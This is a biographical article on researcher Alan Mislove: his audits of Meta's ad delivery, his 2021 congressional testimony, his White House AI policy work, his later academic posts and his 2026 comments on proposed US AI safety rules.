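Imana and colleagues ran real-world ads in pairs, one version with VRS and one without. VRS reduced the variance, but the ads it adjusted reached fewer people and cost more for each person reached. Advertisers paid that extra cost, not Meta, so an advertiser with a fixed budget would tell fewer people about a home or a job.

The researchers also criticised the terms of the settlement. Because the targets count impressions, Meta could improve its figures by showing an ad to the same people again. For example, if 60 men and 40 women have each seen an ad once, showing it again to 20 of the women gives both groups 60 impressions, although no more women have seen it. Meta could also close a gap by showing the ad to fewer men, which helps nobody. Since an ad with 1,000 impressions counted as much as one with a million, the company could concentrate on small advertisers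 and neglect the biggest campaigns. These loopholes do not prove that Meta exploited them on purpose.

The official checks would not have revealed much of this. Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta paid and the Justice Department had to approve, reviewed compliance every four months. It recalculated the variance from aggregate figures that Meta supplied, ran no test ads and received no information on costs.

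Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an ad's budget into separate campaigns for different demographic groups. Compared with VRS, this reached more people in every group and cost advertisers less, which suggests that much of the extra cost came from Meta's design. Advertisers could not use the method for housing ads, though, because US platforms do not let them target housing, job or credit ads by demographic group. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested a version of budget splitting on Google with a state agency's ads and found that finer targeting reduced skew but raised costs.

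The court's oversight of the settlement and Meta's duty to meet the targets were due to end on 27 June 2026. The Fair Housing Act still applies to the company but does not require VRS or limit variance. Corpus and Koenecke, writing shortly before the deadline, described the system as still in operation. It is unclear whether Meta has kept it since the deadline. The settlement never required VRS for job or credit ads.

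### The testimony of September 2021

On 28 September 2021, nine months before the Meta settlement, Mislove asked Congress to make audits like these easier. He was interim dean at the time and testified by video to a subcommittee of the House science committee. The other witnesses were Laura Edelson, a doctoral candidate at New York University whose team had lost access to Facebook that summer, and Kevin Leicht, a sociologist at the University of Illinois.

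In *Written Testimony of Alan Mislove*, Mislove (2021) argued that society needs independent research to understand how platforms affect it, but that researchers have far too little data and major platforms are attacking their work. He said Congress can and should require platforms to release data, though the rules will need to be written carefully.

Mislove's own work illustrated the second point. His group had spent over a year learning how to use Facebook's ad system to measure its algorithm, and more than $25,000 on ads, but could still say little about how Facebook treated other people's ads. The subcommittee's chairman, Bill Foster, found it odd that researchers had to pay the company they were studying. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's transcript, *The Disinformation Black Box* (2022), he also asked whether Facebook might recognise Mislove and show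 him a distorted picture. Mislove said this worried him, and that the group sometimes ran ads from accounts that did not reveal who was behind them.

Relying on the companies' own data had not worked well either. Facebook had recently admitted that a dataset it gave to researchers left out about half of its US users, which cast doubt on the studies that used it. The company had also blocked the accounts of Edelson's team and, according to Mislove, threatened the European group AlgorithmWatch with legal action.

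Mislove used ad targeting to show why rules on data would need care. Barring advertisers from choosing their audience by race or gender can make an ad's delivery more skewed, even though a lawmaker might expect it to make ads fairer. The target audience tends to become larger, which gives the platform's algorithm more freedom to choose who sees the ad. He gave the skewed delivery of the janitor job ads in the 2019 study as an example. That experiment does not show that removing targeting options makes skew worse, because it did not compare the same ad before and after such a change. Either way, regulators need data on both the people an advertiser targets and the people who see the ad, as Mislove concluded. At the time, Facebook published demographic figures only for the people who saw political ads, and Google only for those whom advertisers had targeted.

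#### Privacy

Foster expected platforms to object that some of their data were trade secrets and that users had a right to privacy. The subcommittee's senior Republican, Jay Obernolte, also saw a tension between openness and privacy. Foster asked Mislove whether privacy could justify giving paying advertisers more data than researchers. Mislove said no, because the figures he received as an advertiser were aggregates, such as the fraction of viewers who were men, and revealed nothing about individuals. He said that when Facebook cited privacy, it was protecting advertisers. In his written statement, he added that scientists already had procedures for protecting the people they study.

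This answer works well for advertising totals but less well for detailed records of what individuals post and read, which some of the research discussed at the hearing would need. Foster mentioned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data through an app presented as research. Totals do not always protect privacy either. Mislove noted in the same statement that his group had found several ways for malicious advertisers to extract private information through Facebook's ad tools, which the company then fixed.

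Another Democrat on the subcommittee, Sean Casten, asked whether people should own their data. Mislove suggested giving users a legal right to all the data a company holds on them, so they could donate it to researchers. He acknowledged that getting each person's consent would make some studies harder. Obernolte, who had helped draft California's consumer privacy law, doubted that such a right would do much about misinformation. He thought the cause was a business model that depends on holding people's attention.

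#### The two bills

Mislove endorsed two bills in his written statement. The Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act would have required platforms to keep records of how their algorithms worked, report on how they moderated content and maintain libraries of ads. The Social Media DATA Act would have given researchers access to detailed ad libraries. He said both took "meaningful steps" towards the access researchers needed. Neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2023, the month Mislove started work at the White House.

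## White House service and the return to Northeastern

Mislove planned to spend a year at the White House but stayed for about nineteen months. He joined OSTP in January 2023 in a temporary post as assistant director for data and democracy (Stening, *Northeastern professor headed to White House’s Office of Science Technology Policy*, 2023). He paused his teaching and research but did not leave the university, and he expected to keep advising Elizabeth Mynatt, the dean of Khoury College, as needed. By the time he left the White House in August 2024, he was Deputy US Chief Technology Officer for Privacy.

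It is unclear when Mislove's title changed. He had the new one by May 2024, when he spoke at a workshop on consumer protection. On his website, he says he was deputy chief technology officer "during most of 2023 and 2024", without mentioning his first title. A May 2026 Northeastern Global News article, *Why is the government considering new rules on AI safety?*, also uses the later title in describing his work on an order that President Biden signed in October 2023. Either the title changed within his first ten months, or both accounts use his last title for the whole period.

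### The office and its staff

Besides advising the president, OSTP coordinates technology policy across the federal government. Much of its influence depends on what other parts of the government adopt, because it is not a regulator. Its technology staff worked under the Principal Deputy US Chief Technology Officer, who was Alexander Macgillivray in early 2023 and Deirdre Mulligan by early 2024. Mulligan, a lawyer by training, had been a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, for 23 years.

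Mislove lists his areas of work as AI, privacy and government use of technology. Mulligan covered all three in an early 2024 speech that the White House published. She did not mention Mislove, so the speech describes the office's work without showing what he contributed.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House had released its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, three months before Mislove arrived. The Blueprint set out nonbinding principles for automated systems. Under these principles, the systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should protect people's data. People should know when such a system is in use, get an explanation of its decisions, and be able to choose a human being instead or reach one if the system fails.

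Mislove told Stening that it described the "ideal properties we would want in automated systems" and was meant to let everyone benefit from the technology. The principle on discrimination covers the kind of harm that his Facebook audits had measured.

### The AI order and the government's own algorithms

Biden's executive order of October 2023 turned some of these principles into instructions. Among other things, it directed federal agencies to set standards for AI safety and security, protect privacy and advance civil rights. Mislove helped draft the order, according to Northeastern Global News. *Los algoritmos tienen el poder de influir en la gente*, Pérez Colomé's November 2024 interview with Mislove in the Spanish newspaper El País, also credits him with a part in it. Neither account identifies the passages he worked on. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office,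 in January 2025.

Mislove told Pérez Colomé that defining rules for the government's own use of AI was one of the main things he and his colleagues worked on, and that transparency was central to those rules. He said that if an algorithm makes a decision that could harm someone, the government should notify that person and give them a way to appeal. He also recalled that every department wanted to find out how AI would affect it.

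He was probably referring to the draft policy released in November 2023 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the management of federal agencies. As Mulligan described it, the draft set stricter conditions for AI that affects people's rights or safety. For example, an agency that wanted software to help decide who receives a benefit would have to assess the likely impact, consult the people concerned, test the software under real conditions, obtain an independent evaluation and keep monitoring the results. Agencies would also have to report publicly on where they used AI.

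Independent evaluation and real-world testing resemble the audits Mislove had been doing for a decade. Facebook and Uber never had to agree to his audits or help with them, whereas the draft would have made evaluation a condition of using the system. However, the draft applied only to the government, not to private platforms.

The order also had OMB ask the public how to improve privacy impact assessments, which federal agencies use to check their compliance with privacy rules and manage the risks of collecting personal data. The request covered how the assessments could better address harms that AI makes worse, and comments were due by 1 April 2024. Mulligan's team was also working with the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security on police use of facial recognition. Both subjects fell within Mislove's remit, but no source credits him with a specific role in either.

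Mulligan also pointed out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against discrimination at work, had made it an enforcement priority to address employers' use of AI, including AI that targets job advertisements. Such targeting was close to Mislove's research, although she did not connect the two.

In May 2024, Mislove spoke at ConPro, a workshop where computer scientists and lawyers discuss technology and consumer protection. His speaker biography there describes his job as working "to improve privacy protections for all Americans". Other contributors that year proposed studies of the data that cars collect, scam calls in languages other than English, and designs that trick people into spending money or giving up information. One proposal was about how researchers could collect evidence that regulators can use, a question that had already come up in Mislove's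 phone number and ad delivery studies.

### Posts since August 2024

Mislove returned to Northeastern University as a professor and senior associate dean for academic affairs, the post he had held before he left. The university still listed him with both titles in August 2026, and there is no sign of a newer post.

He has also been interim executive director of the university's Institute for Experiential AI. The institute works on practical uses of AI and on what Northeastern Global News' *Northeastern names Usama Fayyad to lead Institute of Experiential Artificial Intelligence* calls "human-centered" AI. Mislove gives no dates, but he served between two permanent directors, Usama Fayyad and Samuel Scarpino. SXSW's *Usama Fayyad*, a speaker page for the Texas festival's 2025 programme, still describes Fayyad as executive director, and the institute's *Our People* listed Scarpino in the post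 by July 2026. Mislove therefore probably filled in at some point between early 2025 and mid-2026. The start date is less certain because SXSW's speakers supply their own descriptions, and Fayyad's may have been out of date.

Mislove's website lists him as a former senior privacy expert at the Federal Trade Commission, again without dates. The job does not appear in his CV, which runs to early 2022, or in his ConPro biography, which says he was "most recently" a professor before joining the White House. He most likely worked for the commission after August 2024, but he could have advised it part-time during 2022. What he worked on there is not public. The commission's 2019 settlement with Facebook had covered the misuse of phone numbers that he and Venkatadri found.

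For 2026 he was a programme co-chair of the Internet Measurement Conference, where he had published the 2007 study of social networks, the BitTorrent study and the Uber study. Programme chairs run the selection of papers. The Internet Measurement Conference (2026) set two submission deadlines, in November 2025 and April 2026, for a meeting in Karlsruhe, Germany, from 12 to 16 October. Reviewers could accept a paper, reject it or, if it was promising but unfinished, let the authors revise and resubmit it once. The committee for the second deadline had more than 100 members, including Wilson, two of Mislove's former advisees and researchers at Google and Meta.

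### Trading on Solana

Mislove's time in government left a gap in his research. Northeastern's selection of his recent papers includes nothing between 2022 and 2025, when he, his doctoral student Nicole Gerzon and three colleagues published *Quantifying the Threat of Sandwiching MEV on Jito*. The paper concerns Solana, a blockchain, which is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. Most validators, the computers that add transactions to the record, ran software called Jito.

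"MEV" stands for maximal extractable value, the profit someone can make by choosing which transactions go into the record and in what order. Sandwiching is one way to make it. Suppose a token costs $1 and a trader orders 1,000 of them, accepting any price up to $1.05. An attacker who sees the order in time buys tokens first, which pushes the price up. The trader's order then goes through at close to $1.05, which pushes the price higher still. The attacker immediately sells. The trader has paid up to $50 more than necessary and may never find out why.

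Mislove had been studying blockchains since at least 2017. As with Facebook ads, people depend on a system that ranks or orders things by rules they can't see, and somebody else may profit from the order. In 2021 he and his former advisor Krishna Gummadi published a paper with others on how Bitcoin transactions are ordered, which argued for "chain neutrality". The phrase echoes network neutrality, the issue behind their BitTorrent study thirteen years earlier.

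### The El País interview

Mislove gave Pérez Colomé the interview while in Madrid to speak at the 2024 Internet Measurement Conference. Trump had just won the presidential election, and people were asking whether X, formerly Twitter, had helped him.

Mislove thought algorithms could matter a great deal to democracy. Many people now get their news from platforms such as X and TikTok, which have far more content than anyone can view and so need algorithms to select it. He said voters need to hear the arguments on both sides, but the algorithms are designed to keep people on the platform, and the best way to do that is to show them what already interests them.

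He was much less sure that algorithms change people's opinions. "I don't think we really know the answer", he said (translated). He studies the algorithms and leaves their effects on people mostly to sociologists. Understanding one system can take months or years, and by then the company has often changed it.

Mislove had seen a chart suggesting that X recommended more right-wing content, and he accepted that this might be true. He did not know whether the algorithm was favouring that content or right-wing users were posting more, but said he could design an experiment to find out.

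His own research had taught him to be wary. About ten years earlier, people had complained that two customers searching for the same flight saw different prices. After a year of experiments, his team found that the differences were usually due to chance, although some companies charged different prices on phones and computers, and others varied them by country. He was similarly doubtful that phones secretly listen to conversations to choose ads. People notice the one time an ad matches something they said and forget the many times it doesn't, and advertisers may also link the profiles of people who live together.

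He was still wary of the companies. He said that a few of them had an astonishing influence on how people talk and think, and that it was easy to imagine this getting out of control. Asked about the next five years, he said he was hopeful because the public had become more aware of algorithms and governments were seriously grappling with them, so that in five or ten years they might have found a balance. His more pessimistic view was that governments will struggle to keep up because the technology moves so fast and the companies are so powerful.

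Northeastern University's list of his press appearances includes an undated Miami Herald story about McDonald's using AI to work out what customers will pay. Mislove said consumers found this "very unfair" and felt "like they're getting ripped off". The excerpt does not include a view on whether the practice should be legal.

### Comments on AI safety rules in May 2026

By May 2026 the Trump administration, which had revoked the order Mislove helped write, was considering safety rules of its own. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said an executive order might regulate AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Other officials quickly played this down. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote that the administration was not in the "business of picking winners and losers", and a senior official told Politico that it preferred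 partnership with companies to regulation. The New York Times reported that a working group of executives and officials might review models before release.

Mislove told Northeastern Global News that the likely cause was Claude Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic had announced in April. Anthropic had given it only to selected companies, including Apple and Microsoft, so they could look for weaknesses in their software. Anthropic said the model could find "zero-day" bugs, which Mislove explained are security flaws that nobody yet knows about. In the worst case, an attacker could use one to take control of a machine remotely.

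He said that people find zero-day bugs all the time, but he was struck by Anthropic's statement that Mythos had found them in widely used code that had been open to public inspection for years. He thought the release had probably shown the government how dangerous the technology could be in the wrong hands, especially those of foreign powers. The administration had concentrated on winning a race in AI, he said, and "This is them coming face to face with reality". He had been out of the White House for nearly two years by then, so this was an informed guess about the administration's motives. Fayyad, by then Northeastern's senior vice provost for AI and data strategy, made the same guess.

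Mislove was glad that the administration had recognised AI's risks and the part it could play in steering the technology's development. He expected AI to affect the whole economy. He supported a role for the government in testing, saying it had "the right combination of expertise and positionality to do some testing" on "particular issues". He did not name those issues in the article, or say whether companies should have to submit their models or the government should be able to block a release.

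Fayyad was more doubtful. He was not sure the agencies could vet models quickly or competently enough, and he wanted Congress to make it easier to hold companies liable for problems their systems cause.
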